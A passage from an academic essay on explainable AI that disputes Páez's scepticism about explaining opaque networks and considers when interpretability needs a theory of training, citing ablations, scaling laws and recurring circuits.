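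Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, would give up on scientific explanation of opaque networks. One of his reasons is that nobody can verify the parameters in the hidden layers, since many different settings would predict equally well. That is wrong for any network whose parameters are available, because anyone can read which of those settings the network has.

Páez proposes judging understanding by how successfully people use a system. Success in use is too weak a test of faithfulness, because the users in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment did better with heat maps of random words. A stricter test, which still wouldn't require a theory of learning, would be whether people can use an explanation to predict the effects of changes they haven't yet tried.

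### Which aims need a theory

Researchers don't need a theory of why training succeeded to predict or alter how one trained model behaves under conditions they have tested. A lender can find out whether a higher income would have reversed a decision by running the model again, and a developer can measure how an ablation changes the refusal rate on a set of prompts. Further training could make either result out of date.

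Explaining why a mechanism exists requires evidence about training, such as checkpoints, repeated runs or experiments that change the training itself. Researchers can often gather this evidence for a single mechanism without a general theory. A theory would let them identify which features of the data and the training procedure produced the mechanism, as the equation for deep linear networks does, and predict whether the same mechanism will appear elsewhere.

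Theory is most valuable where an explanation can't be tested, as with a model that doesn't exist yet or inputs that nobody can collect in advance. Even then, a well-tested regularity can sometimes replace theory. Scaling laws predict a large model's average error from the errors of smaller ones, although Simon and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably derive the exponents in those laws. Some circuits recur across models of different sizes, but no comparable law predicts when a circuit will reappear in the next model or when a feature will keep its meaning on unfamiliar text. Researchers therefore have to retest an explanation before extending it to a new model or a new kind of input.
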